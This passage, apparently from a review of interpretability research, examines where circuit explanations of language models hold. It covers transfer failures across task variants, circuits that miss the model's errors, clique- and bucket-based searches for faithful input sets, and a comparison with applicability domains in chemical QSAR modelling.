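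In the other direction, the last-item circuit scored 1.22 on first-item questions. This counts as a successful transfer because only scores below 1 can fail under the rule, although 1.22 is as far from a perfect score of 1 as 0.78 is. A circuit from lists of eight items scored 1.98 on lists of two and also passed. The IOI circuit's 2.586 on TripleIO would almost certainly pass too. In some of the successful transfers, then, the circuit overshoots the model, and these circuits probably match the model on fewer inputs than the table suggests.

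The researchers regard the seven pairs that fail in both directions as their strongest evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms. Three of these come from replacing the names in IOI prompts with labels such as "Person X", which made the circuits fail in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on the labels, while the circuit for labels scored 0.83. Another three involve the last position in entity binding. The seventh, in Llama, compares IOI prompts about three people with prompts that contain a filler sentence.

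Not all seven cases are clear-cut. In one, a shortfall of 5.9 points only just exceeded the noise floor of 5.3. That floor accounts for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the discovery prompts, which can also affect the result. When a circuit transfers in only one direction, the reason may simply be that the circuit for the harder variant contains everything the easier one needs.

When a circuit fails to transfer, it does not match the model on the new inputs. The cause may be a second mechanism, or a single mechanism that the discovery prompts activated only in part, but this makes little difference to the faithful domain.

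### One circuit for two mechanisms

Discovering the circuit on a wider mix of prompts raises its scores, but a second set of experiments in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows why the higher scores can mislead.

In Llama, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The circuit for entity binding scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. The two tasks evidently rely on different edges. But a single circuit of the same size, discovered on an equal mix of prompts from both tasks, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

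This is possible because the discovery method averages over prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one edge has an importance of 0.8 on addition prompts and 0 on entity-binding prompts, a second edge has the reverse, and thousands of irrelevant edges have an importance of 0.01 on both. In the mixture, each of the first two edges averages 0.4, forty times the score of an irrelevant edge, so both are included in the circuit. On an addition prompt, the second edge is then present without being needed, just as it is in the full model. It usually does little harm there, and the faithfulness score does not penalize the circuit for including it.

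The edges of the mixed circuit fit this account. 28% of them occur in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Since all three circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit contains only about 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it scores just as well on addition. More than half of the addition circuit's edges were therefore unnecessary, which left room for the second mechanism.

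A circuit can work on a second task even when that task supplies less than half of the prompts used to find the circuit. In GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on indirect object identification (IOI). When IOI prompts made up 30% of the discovery set, the resulting circuit scored 88% as high as a dedicated IOI circuit, and at 40% it matched the dedicated circuit's score.

With a cruder discovery method, the mechanisms combined less neatly in two of nine task pairs. In one, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. The researchers claim only that discovery can merge mechanisms and that the faithfulness score doesn't show when this has happened. They propose grouping prompts before discovery by the edges that matter for each one. Without a step like this, a high score on a broad set of prompts is evidence that the circuit's edges are enough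 for that set, but not that one mechanism explains all of it.

### Changing only the words

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared 75 copying circuits across a much narrower change in the inputs. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model should then output the target. They drew all the words in a prompt from one of four bands, based on how often each word occurs in the model's training text. They matched the bands for word length and added a control condition that samples words in proportion to their frequency. They ran circuit discovery three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models.

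Circuits from different bands differed only slightly more than circuits from repeated runs on the same band. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the Jaccard index (shared edges divided by all distinct edges) averaged 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. The gap was statistically reliable in all five models and never larger than 0.032.

To test whether these differences matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the edges common to all five conditions and added those specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band. If the extra edges implemented a special mechanism for rare words, they should have helped much less on common ones.

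They also ran interchange interventions on the full models, not the circuits, by patching the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output was the source prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and this rate was almost the same whether the two prompts came from the same band or different ones.

Such a negative result is convincing only if the tests can detect different mechanisms when they exist. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicates which rule applies. Under the first rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a query word and output the word that followed it. Under the second, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it memorized in training.

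Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorized answers, and removing MLP blocks did the reverse. This confirmed, before any circuit discovery, that the two rules used different parts of the model. In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79 and worked equally well in each other's place. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

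The control makes the result on word frequency more credible, but the control is an easy case because one rule depends on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. Two mechanisms that share most of their components would be harder to tell apart. The discovery method also keeps or removes each edge at all positions at once, so the circuits can't show a difference in the word at which a head is active, like the one between IOI and DoubleIO. The study covers one family of models and, apart from a smaller experiment on verb agreement, one task.

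### Whether the two results conflict

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* finds that circuits often fail on close variants of a task, while Bayat Makou and colleagues find that different-looking circuits perform the same function. What each paper varied explains most of the disagreement. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the form of the prompt fixed. Most of the failures in the first paper followed a change in the number of items, their position or the form of the sentence. On sequence completion, the task closest to copying, circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of variants.

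The criteria for success also differ between papers. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two bands of rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on the more common words, but circuits from the more common words reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the somewhat larger size of the rare-word circuits, and verb agreement didn't show the same pattern. A rule that counts any shortfall larger than the noise as a failure might well have classed some of these pairs as one-way transfers.

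Neither paper's results support judging whether circuits share a mechanism by how much they overlap. The copying circuits with an average Jaccard index of 0.37 were largely interchangeable, while the seven pairs that failed in both directions had a median of 0.45. (These figures aren't strictly comparable because the two studies used different discovery methods and circuit sizes.) Even circuits discovered on two halves of the same variant had an index of only 0.58. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) traced part of this instability to the importance scores. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, an edge's exact causal effect varied widely from one prompt to the next. Across three tasks and three models, resampling or paraphrasing the discovery prompts often produced quite different circuits.

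Differences in circuit structure are more informative when the model's behaviour changes on the same inputs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided the addition of two numbers into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each, from one to eight. For each subtask, Sun estimated the importance of every edge in Google's Gemma-2-2B, then compared subtasks by the rank correlation of these estimates.

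At a threshold of 0.6, the subtasks fell into roughly five families, such as problems with equally long numbers and problems with a longer first number. Accuracy declined smoothly within a family but shifted sharply between families. Swapping the two numbers, which should make no difference to a model that has learned addition properly, sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%. The number of families depends on the threshold, and at 0.4 there is only one. Correlated importance scores also don't show whether one family's circuit would work on another's problems. But the shifts in accuracy make it harder to dismiss the families as noise, and they suggest that a sharp change in accuracy, which is easy to measure, might indicate where a circuit stops working.

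The results for copying don't show that the words in a prompt can always be changed without affecting how well a circuit holds. The three-step algorithm for IOI doesn't depend on the object, yet the object in the patch prompt had a large effect on how well the IOI circuit matched the model. The object in the task prompt also matters, particularly when the model gets the answer wrong.

### Right answers and wrong answers

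Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, divided test prompts by whether the full model answers them correctly. They then measured how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model in each group:

A_ok = P(circuit's answer = model's answer | model is right),

A_err = P(circuit's answer = model's answer | model is wrong).

In the second group, where the model answers incorrectly, the circuit agrees with the model only if it gives the same wrong answer. For IOI, the researchers consider only the two names, so whenever the circuit disagrees with the model in this group, it gives the right name.

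GPT-2 small gave the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. Under mean ablation, the published circuit reproduced 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 15.2% of its errors. Because errors are rare, the circuit still agrees with the model on nearly 99% of all prompts, and its normalized faithfulness is 0.956. Circuits found by three automated methods had the same weakness. Across all four circuits, agreement was 97.3–99.5% when the model was right and 11.4–41.7% when it was wrong. The automated methods were designed to match the model's full output probabilities, so the gap can't be explained by objectives that favor correct answers.

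Circuits reproduce a model's errors less well than its right answers, partly because errors are rare in the discovery prompts. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight during discovery, the circuits' average agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on IOI errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on right answers. On a set of difficult science questions, a Gemma model was wrong on 38% of the discovery prompts, yet a circuit with 1% of its edges reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

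Circuits also reproduce errors less often than right answers partly because a model's errors tend to occur when its two best answers have similar scores, and a slight mismatch between circuit and model can then reverse their order. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with right answers whose scores were equally close. For a Llama model on the same science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, which is less than its 54.9% on errors. That circuit was poor at close answers in general, whether they were right or wrong. On IOI, however, circuits still reproduced errors less often than equally close right answers in every configuration tested. Not every circuit does worse on errors, though. One docstring circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers.

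To find out what the IOI circuit lacks, Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads that would restore the model's errors when added at particular positions, and settled on 63 additions. They tested the extended circuit on 26,000 fresh prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. It reproduced 75.1% of these errors, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit. Agreement on the model's right answers was 98.9% for the extended circuit and 99.3% for the original. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name until its agreement on right answers fell by the same amount reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. The additions therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

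Much of that information comes from the object. Of the 137 newly reproduced errors, 107 turned back into right answers when the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object's position with what they would have read from the word "snack". In 68 of these cases, the correction disappeared when the researchers held the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed, so there the object acts through heads that were already in the circuit. The published account of the S-inhibition heads mentions only which name is repeated and where it first appeared, and leaves out the object's influence, which decides which name the model chooses on these prompts.

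## Finding the inputs on which an explanation holds

A transfer test can reveal a boundary only where somebody thought to look for one. For example, researchers wrote IOI prompts about three people because they suspected that the number of people might matter. Researchers can also start without guessing which differences matter. They intervene on a large sample of inputs, sort the inputs by the results, and then look for what the successful ones have in common.

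### The largest subset without a failure

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained BERT, Google's 2018 language model, on pairs of sentences that followed a fixed pattern. One of their hypotheses was that the network computes the relation between the two sentences' object phrases ("odd idea" is narrower than "idea") and then uses it to produce its answer.

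They took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and ran an interchange intervention on every ordered pair, a million in all. They then built a graph with the examples as nodes, connecting two examples if the interventions in both directions gave the answer the hypothesis predicted. Within a clique, a set of nodes that are all connected to each other, every intervention gives the predicted answer. The largest clique is therefore the largest subset of the sample on which the hypothesis holds exactly.

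Cliques can also form at locations that play no part in the computation. If the object phrases are related in the same way in two examples, the hypothesis predicts that swapping will leave the answer unchanged, and swapping at an unused location always does. A hundred such examples would form a clique at any unused location. Geiger and colleagues therefore counted only cliques with at least one "impactful" edge, where the swap should change the answer. This excludes unused locations, but it is lenient because one such edge is enough for a clique of any size.

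For almost every type of phrase, the largest clique in BERT covered a substantial share of the 1,000 examples. The cliques were much smaller in a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that got 46% of the test questions right, compared with 88% for BERT. The reported sizes are the largest found at any location searched, which makes both networks look somewhat better than they otherwise would.

A perfect subset can be very small. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, 2020) had earlier studied 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one word. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" implies that they are not holding flowers, but without "not", holding flowers implies holding plants. The proposed algorithm finds the relation between the two words and reverses it if the sentence contains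 "not". After about 7 million swaps at the most promising of 36 locations in BERT, a greedy search found subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples without a failure. The largest covers under 4% of the data and contains only 13 of the 69 distinct narrower words (such as "flowers"), which the researchers take as a sign that the subset is a coherent region of meaning.

Chance would not produce such subsets. If every pair passed or failed on a coin flip, the expected number of cliques of size k among n examples would be

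C(n, k) × (1/2)^(k(k−1)/2),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples. For n = 2,678 and k = 21 this is about 10⁻¹¹, in line with the paper's statement that fewer than 10⁻⁸ subsets larger than 20 should occur. The coin-flip model isn't the most worrying alternative, though. An idle location produces large cliques without any luck. Many pairs in the four subsets did have swaps that changed the network's answer, and this is better evidence than the tiny probability.

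The subsets may also be small because the criterion is strict. Suppose each pair of inputs passes with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. A set of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, and the probability that they all pass is below 10⁻²¹. The largest clique can therefore be small even when the explanation is nearly correct.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues considered the perfect-subset criterion too rigid for this reason. In their version of the graph, an edge has a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the two swaps succeed. The average weight over a set of inputs is its IIA, and the researchers choose the IIA they require. They also assign different inputs to different algorithms and call the result a combined causal model.

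Pîslar and colleagues illustrate the idea with the sum x + y + z, where each number runs from 1 to 10. In one possible combined model, a layer holds x + y when x is at most 3, and y + z when x is 4, 5 or 6. For larger x, the combined model uses a trivial model, which assumes only that the layer determines the final sum. The trivial model is always right but explains nothing, so they define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model, which is 60% in this example.

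A greedy procedure assigns the inputs to candidate algorithms. For each algorithm, it ranks the inputs by how well they connect to the others in that algorithm's graph, then goes down the list and adds inputs as long as the IIA of the set stays above the required level. It assigns the largest set to its algorithm and repeats the process with the remaining inputs. When no more inputs can be added to any algorithm, it assigns the rest to the trivial model.

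For the summing network, the researchers applied this to layer 7, one of the layers where no single hypothesis had a high IIA. Combining "y is still separate" with "x + y is complete" covered more inputs than either alone when the required IIA was between 0.9 and 1, but the difference disappeared at 0.8.

The gain is easier to quantify in their second task, which has only 64 possible inputs. GPT-2 small learned to evaluate formulas such as NOT ((NOT X) AND Y). It could work from the inside outwards or first move the outer NOT inwards, which turns this formula into X OR (NOT Y). At layer 10, none of the hypotheses in the combinations that Pîslar and colleagues describe covered more than half of the formulas on its own without a failed swap. One combination covered 75% and another covered 88%. The second combination is the hypothesis that the layer holds the operator in front of X for some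 formulas and, for others, the value of X after both operators have acted on it.

The required IIA matters a great deal because an idle location passes 75% of the tests of the hypothesis that it holds X. Half of all swaps insert the value that is already there, so the hypothesis predicts no change. In half of the remaining swaps, the rest of the formula determines the answer whatever X is, since "false AND anything" is false. At a required IIA of 0.8, every candidate covered all 64 formulas, alone or combined. This is weak evidence for any of them, and the results at 1.0 are much more convincing.

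Strength also overstates how complete a combined model is, because the greedy procedure checks swaps only within each group. In the example with x, y and z, two groups of 30% each give a strength of 60%, but swaps within these groups make up only 0.3² + 0.3² = 18% of all ordered pairs. The combined model makes no prediction for a swap from an input with x = 8 into one with x = 2, because it doesn't define x + y as an internal quantity when x is 8. Strength also gives "y is still separate" the same weight as "x + y is complete", although the first explains far less about how the network adds.

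### Sorting inputs into buckets

Pîslar and colleagues could list every possible input. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, which appeared in May 2026, adapts the graph to tasks where researchers have only a sample and need a rule for new inputs. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a task and a set of inputs, and keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Propose an algorithm and find a location in the network for one of its variables. If the IIA there is close to perfect, there is little left to diagnose, and if it is no better than chance, the location is probably wrong. The method is meant for scores in between.
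3. Run swaps between all pairs of inputs and draw an edge wherever both directions succeed. Find a large, densely connected group in this "interchangeability graph", call it a bucket and remove it. Repeat this if more than one bucket is wanted, and put whatever remains in a last bucket.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest clique is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large graph. The third step therefore uses a greedy search, run once from each of the ten inputs with the most edges. Each run repeatedly adds the input that leaves the group's density (the share of pairs joined by an edge) highest, and stops when every addition would bring the density below 0.98. The search keeps the largest of the ten groups, but may miss a larger one.

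With a threshold of 0.98, one failed swap no longer splits a good group. But the threshold only limits the share of failing pairs and guarantees nothing about a particular input, so it can also admit an input that doesn't belong. For example, 99 inputs that are all consistent with one another have 4,851 edges. Adding an input that fails with every one of them brings the number of pairs to 4,950, and 4,851 / 4,950 is exactly 0.98. In a large bucket, about 1% of the inputs could fail with all the others in this way.

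### The logic task by hand

The first experiment uses a task with a known answer. GPT-2 small learned to decide, with 99.7% accuracy, whether (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃ is true. Each of the three conditions compares two of six tokens in the prompt. For example, o₁ is true if the third and fifth tokens differ. The researchers deliberately began with a crude hypothesis, that some location holds the final answer and nothing else matters. At one location partway through the network, this hypothesis had an IIA of about 0.78.

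Suppose that the location really holds only o₃. Four inputs are enough to show what the swaps would do.

| Input | o₁ | o₂ | o₃ | o₁ AND o₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | false | true | false | true |
| B | false | true | false | false | false |
| C | true | true | false | true | true |
| D | true | true | true | true | true |

The crude hypothesis predicts that the network will give the source's answer after a swap, but the network combines the source's o₃ with the base's o₁ AND o₂.

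If we patch A into B, the prediction is "true", and the network computes false OR true, which is true. If we patch B into A, the prediction is "false", and the network computes false OR false, which is false. Both swaps succeed, so A and B share an edge, and both swaps change the answer.

If we patch C into B, the hypothesis predicts "true" because C's answer is true. But C's o₃ is false, so the network computes false OR false and the swap fails. The reverse swap also fails, because the network computes true OR false where the hypothesis predicts "false". B and C therefore have no edge between them.

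A swap fails only if the source's o₃ is false and the two inputs differ on o₁ AND o₂. If the three conditions are independent and each is true half the time, the source's o₃ is false with probability 1/2, and the inputs differ on o₁ AND o₂ with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. The expected IIA is therefore 1 − 3/16, or about 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. The largest consistent set consists of all inputs on which o₁ AND o₂ is false, three quarters of the total. The greedy search put these inputs in one bucket and those on which o₁ AND o₂ is true in the other.

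*Bucketing the Good Apples* describes the crude hypothesis as locally faithful within each bucket. This is right for the first bucket, where the answer always equals o₃. In the second, C and D share an edge, but the answer is always true, so no swap between them could change anything and an idle location would also score 100%. The second bucket wouldn't count under the rule that Geiger and colleagues used in 2021.

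The researchers applied the method again to o₁ AND o₂. One location held this variable almost perfectly. An earlier one fitted only partly, and its main bucket contained inputs on which o₁ is false. The researchers concluded that the network computes o₁ and o₂ first, then their conjunction, and then the answer. But when o₁ is false, o₁ AND o₂ is also false, so the explanation again predicts no change from any swap within the bucket. Better support comes from a separate search over all the variables, which placed o₃ at the first partial location and o₁ at the second. The bucket boundaries suggested the right variables to search for, which may be the method's most practical use.

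### A rule for positions in a list

The second experiment uses a pretrained model, Google's Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Each prompt lists ten people who each fill a container with a drink ("John fills a cup with beer") and then asks who filled one of the containers. The hypothesis is that the model finds the position of that container in the list and then retrieves the person at that position. If so, patching the activations at the end of one prompt into a second prompt should make the model name the person in the second list whose position matches that of the container asked about in the first.

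At layer 15 this worked well for positions near the start and end of the list, but poorly for those in the middle. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger had found the same pattern in 2025 by checking the positions one at a time. The researchers asked whether the graph would reveal the pattern without anyone sorting the prompts by position. They ran all the swaps among 512 correctly answered prompts, and only 24% of pairs had an edge. The questions in the main bucket were mostly about the first three positions and the last, and those in the remaining bucket were mostly about the other six.

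The main bucket contains four of the ten positions. If the questions are spread evenly over the positions, pairs within this bucket make up 16% of all pairs and supply most of the 24% that succeed. About one in ten of the other pairs also succeeds. In roughly three quarters of the main bucket's pairs, the two prompts ask about different positions, so the swap has to change the answer. An idle location would fail on all of those pairs, so this bucket isn't empty in the way that the second logic bucket is.

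To get a rule for new prompts, the researchers trained one classifier on the position alone. It learned to accept the first three positions and the last. Among the new prompts it accepted, the IIA was 90% and the density 81%. These figures imply that about 18% of pairs fail in one direction only and about 1% fail in both, so success often depends on which prompt is the source.

A second classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers. Nearly all of these numbers are zero, and they often correspond to recognisable concepts. This classifier reached an IIA of 98% and a density of 97%. The model's activations evidently contain information about where the explanation holds that position alone does not provide. A fair comparison would also need each classifier's coverage, because a classifier can raise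 its IIA by accepting fewer prompts.

Every bucket has a density of at least 0.98 because the search stops there, so the 98% on new prompts is a much more informative result. But the new prompts come from the same generator, with ten groups, the same sentence pattern, and names, containers and drinks from the same lists of twenty. In these prompts, the tenth position is always the last position. In a prompt with twelve groups, the two would differ, and the experiment doesn't show which one the rule should accept. The autoencoder classifier would classify such a prompt, or even a recipe, but nobody has tested whether it would be right.

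### Languages and cities

The third experiment tests how Llama-3.1-8B represents facts about cities. Given a prompt such as "People in Paris speak", the model should continue with the language. The researchers looked for a subspace of the activations (a set of directions within the activation vector) that holds a city's language and no other fact about the city. They trained the subspace so that swapping it between two cities would change the language the model names without affecting its answers about the country, continent or time zone.

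On held-out data the IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs had an edge. The search then found one bucket almost entirely of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities formed a third bucket with a very low IIA. A classifier using autoencoder features predicted the bucket of unseen cities with 90% accuracy.

This result doesn't show that the explanation holds for English and Spanish. When both cities are English-speaking, the hypothesis predicts "English" before and after the swap, so a subspace with no effect would pass. If, say, 30% of the cities were English-speaking and 20% Spanish-speaking, such a subspace would succeed on 0.3² + 0.2² = 13% of all pairs from these two groups alone, which is close to the trained subspace's score. The researchers conclude that the trained subspace doesn't represent language in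 general, and that training isolated it from the other attributes only by collapsing the distinctions between languages. They think it still preserves some coarse information about each language. Swaps within a bucket can't show even that. Comparing the trained subspace with a random one of the same size would help to settle the question.

A simple remedy is to compute the IIA within each bucket only over pairs for which the hypothesis predicts a changed answer. The English bucket would then have no eligible pairs and so no score, while the list positions would keep most of their pairs. Geiger and colleagues reported their success rates this way in 2021, alongside the clique sizes.

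### Wrong answers and late choices

Both the 2021 clique search and the bucketing method discard inputs that the network answers incorrectly, so that the network's mistakes don't count against the explanation. For an algorithm that always gives the right answer, this removes nothing from the faithful domain, because the inputs the network gets wrong are already outside it.

The discarded inputs matter when someone uses the classifier, because it was trained only on inputs the model answers correctly, and in deployment nobody marks in advance which inputs the model will get wrong. If the classifier accepts one of those, the published IIA doesn't include that false acceptance. The effect is small in the list experiment, where the model was right more than 98% of the time. It would be large for the BiLSTM, because a clique covering 40% of its correctly answered examples would cover only about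 18% of all examples.

A more general worry is that the researchers choose the set after seeing which swaps succeed. With enough inputs and locations to choose from, some set will look good by chance. The large, regular buckets in these experiments are unlikely to be accidents, particularly since the list positions match what Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found by another method. But the researchers also choose how to describe a bucket ("the first three positions and the last") after seeing the results, so the description needs to be tested on inputs that weren't used to write it.

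### Grouping prompts by the edges that matter

All of these methods need a proposed algorithm, and the number of swaps grows with the square of the number of inputs. For example, 512 prompts form more than 260,000 ordered pairs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes a way to divide a set of prompts that takes less computation and doesn't require a hypothesis about what the network computes. It groups the prompts by the edge-importance estimates that circuit discovery normally averages.

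The procedure, DCD-Cluster, first estimates the importance of every edge in the model for each prompt. For each prompt, it finds the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total importance and records whether each edge is in that set as a list of zeros and ones. The list has about ten thousand entries for GPT-2 small and about a million for Llama. DCD-Cluster compresses each list to 20 numbers, then uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group prompts with similar numbers. Finally, it uses ordinary circuit discovery to find one circuit for each group.

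The researchers first tried this on mixtures of different tasks. In all three models, every cluster contained prompts from a single task, although the procedure had no access to the task labels. In GPT-2 small, a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts formed four IOI clusters and three sequence clusters. The circuits from the IOI clusters were faithful on IOI prompts and scored near zero on almost all sequences, and the sequence circuits did the reverse. When the researchers instead split the same prompts at random into seven groups, every group contained both tasks and every circuit worked on both, like the merged circuits that ordinary discovery finds.

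Finding a boundary within one task is a better test than separating IOI from sequence completion, which isn't hard. The researchers looked most closely at the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. For the IOI pairs, all prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, and for entity binding 87–99% did, compared with 50% under random assignment. The clusters' circuits gave a less clear result. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed the same pattern more weakly. Random splits showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random splits.

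Even for the results within a task, the researchers supplied the number of variants in each mixture. Without that number, the procedure typically divided two or three variants into about ten clusters. The researchers acknowledge this, and say that the results show what the grouping can recover when the number of groups is right. Someone exploring an unfamiliar set of prompts wouldn't know that number.

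Prompts in the same cluster rely on similar edges, according to the importance estimates, but clustering doesn't test whether any explanation of those edges is correct. A cluster therefore can't be assumed to be a faithful domain. In GPT-2 small, two clusters consisted of IOI prompts with "Person X" labels, but only one of them produced a circuit that was most faithful on prompts with such labels. The researchers treat clusters as hypotheses about where the mechanism changes. A sensible next step would be to propose an algorithm for each cluster and run the swaps within it, which would need far fewer pairs than running them on the whole set. No published experiment has combined the two methods.

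The paper also leaves open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster. One could estimate each edge's importance on that prompt and choose the cluster with the nearest centre, as long as that centre is within a set distance. Without this limit, every prompt would be assigned to a cluster, even a recipe or a legal notice unlike any prompt in the sample.

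## The applicability domain in chemical modelling

Chemists have long set limits of this kind, because they too build models from one set of examples and apply them to others. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) is a model that predicts a property of a compound, such as its toxicity, from numbers that summarise the compound, called descriptors. Examples of descriptors are its molecular weight, how many chlorine atoms it contains and how readily it dissolves in oil.

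The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, or OECD (2007), gives a simple example in its guidance on QSAR models. The equation predicts how toxic a compound is to the fathead minnow, a small fish:

log LC50 = −0.723 × log Kow − 2.159.

LC50 is the concentration that kills half the fish, in moles per litre. Kow is the compound's concentration in octanol, an oily alcohol, divided by its concentration in water when the two liquids are in contact. For a compound with a log Kow of 2, the equation predicts a log LC50 of −3.605, or about 0.00025 moles per litre. If log Kow is 3, the predicted concentration falls to about 0.00005. The equation comes from 86 compounds that act by the same mechanism, a general sedation called polar narcosis. But it gives a number for any compound with a known Kow, including a nerve poison that kills by a different mechanism.

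A model's applicability domain is the set of compounds for which chemists consider its predictions reliable. Like a circuit's stated domain, it can be too broad or too narrow.

### Why regulators ask for a domain

REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, came into force in 2007. As Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, explain, it lets companies use QSAR predictions where experimental data are missing, provided they can justify the model's validity. Member countries had already agreed in November 2004 on what a regulator should know about a model. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* list five things:

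1. a defined endpoint, meaning the property that the model predicts and how laboratories measure it;
2. an unambiguous algorithm;
3. a defined domain of applicability;
4. measures of how well the model fits its training data, how stable it is and how well it predicts new compounds;
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

The notes to the third principle call QSARs "reductionist models", which can make reliable predictions only for some structures, properties and mechanisms of action. The fifth principle is optional because chemists can't always find a mechanism, and one model may have several plausible interpretations.

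The principles apply to models, but regulators found that even a valid model can produce an unacceptable prediction. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds four principles for individual predictions. The input should be correct, the substance should be within the domain, the prediction should be reliable, and the result should suit the regulatory purpose. Developers describe the model on one standard form, and users describe each prediction on another. The framework's second edition (2024) adds a form for results that combine several predictions. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which helped lead the project, says the framework records the agency's existing practice.

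The framework defines the domain as the structures and property values for which the model predicts with "a given reliability". This reliability has the same role as the tolerance ε in the definition of a faithful domain. The OECD does not specify the level of reliability or how to draw the boundary. If a substance is clearly outside the domain, assessors should not consider the prediction further without a good reason, such as when an experiment is technically impossible. In borderline cases, they rely more on other evidence, particularly how well the model predicts similar substances with known values.

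### Boxes and hulls

The simplest boundary is a range box, which accepts a new compound if the value of each descriptor falls between the lowest and highest values of that descriptor among the training compounds.

Suppose a model has two descriptors, and its training compounds form two tight clusters around (1, 1) and (9, 9). The range box accepts a compound at (1, 9) because each value is within the training range, although no training compound combines a low first value with a high second one. A rotated box avoids this mistake by replacing the descriptors with principal components, which are new axes along the directions in which the data vary most. Here the main axis runs diagonally through both clusters, and (1, 9) is far from it, so the rotated box rejects the compound.

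The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the training compounds. With two descriptors, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the plotted compounds. Both boxes are also convex and contain the same compounds, so the hull is never larger than either. But it is harder to compute, and the OECD guidance warns that the calculation becomes slow with many descriptors.

All three regions include a compound at (5, 5), halfway between the clusters, even though the training set contains nothing like it. The regions are convex, meaning that each contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so they cannot exclude a gap in the middle of the data. Methods based on the density of training compounds can exclude such a gap.

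Such gaps can matter for circuits. In the experiment with lists of ten people and their drinks, the explanation held best for questions about the first three positions and the last. A range box around those four positions runs from 1 to 10, so it would also include positions 4 to 9, where most swaps failed.

### Checking the mechanism

A compound can have ordinary descriptor values and still act unusually. The OECD guidance gives the example of tert-butyl acrylate, in which a bulky group of atoms blocks the reactive part of the molecule and makes it less toxic than related compounds. Other compounds change inside the body. Some dihydroxybenzenes turn into quinones, which are much more reactive, so the model uses the descriptors of the original compound even though the quinone causes the harm.

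Dimitrov and colleagues therefore proposed a stepwise approach in 2005. A new compound has to pass four checks in order:

1. Its physicochemical properties fall within the ranges of the training compounds.
2. Its structure resembles those of compounds that the model predicts correctly.
3. It contains the reactive groups that chemists think cause the effect.
4. It is unlikely to change into something more active through metabolism.

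The second check uses only the training compounds that the model fits well, whereas a range box uses all of them, regardless of fit. The third check requires some theory of why the model works. Each check can only remove compounds, so the full procedure reduces coverage. According to the OECD, no domain method can give certainty, since a compound inside the boundary may have a poor prediction and a compound outside it a good one.

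### A comparison on bioconcentration models

Sahigara and colleagues applied different methods of setting the boundary to the same two models, Model 2 and Model 5, to see how much the choice matters. Both are neural networks that use five descriptors to predict the logarithm of the bioconcentration factor, which measures how much a chemical builds up in an organism relative to the surrounding water.

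The models came from the European project CAESAR, whose researchers had randomly divided 473 compounds into 378 for training and 95 for testing. Sahigara and colleagues took a second test set of 158 compounds from EPI Suite, software for estimating the properties of chemicals. They then dropped one compound with an inadequate structure and 49 that overlapped with the training data, which left 108.

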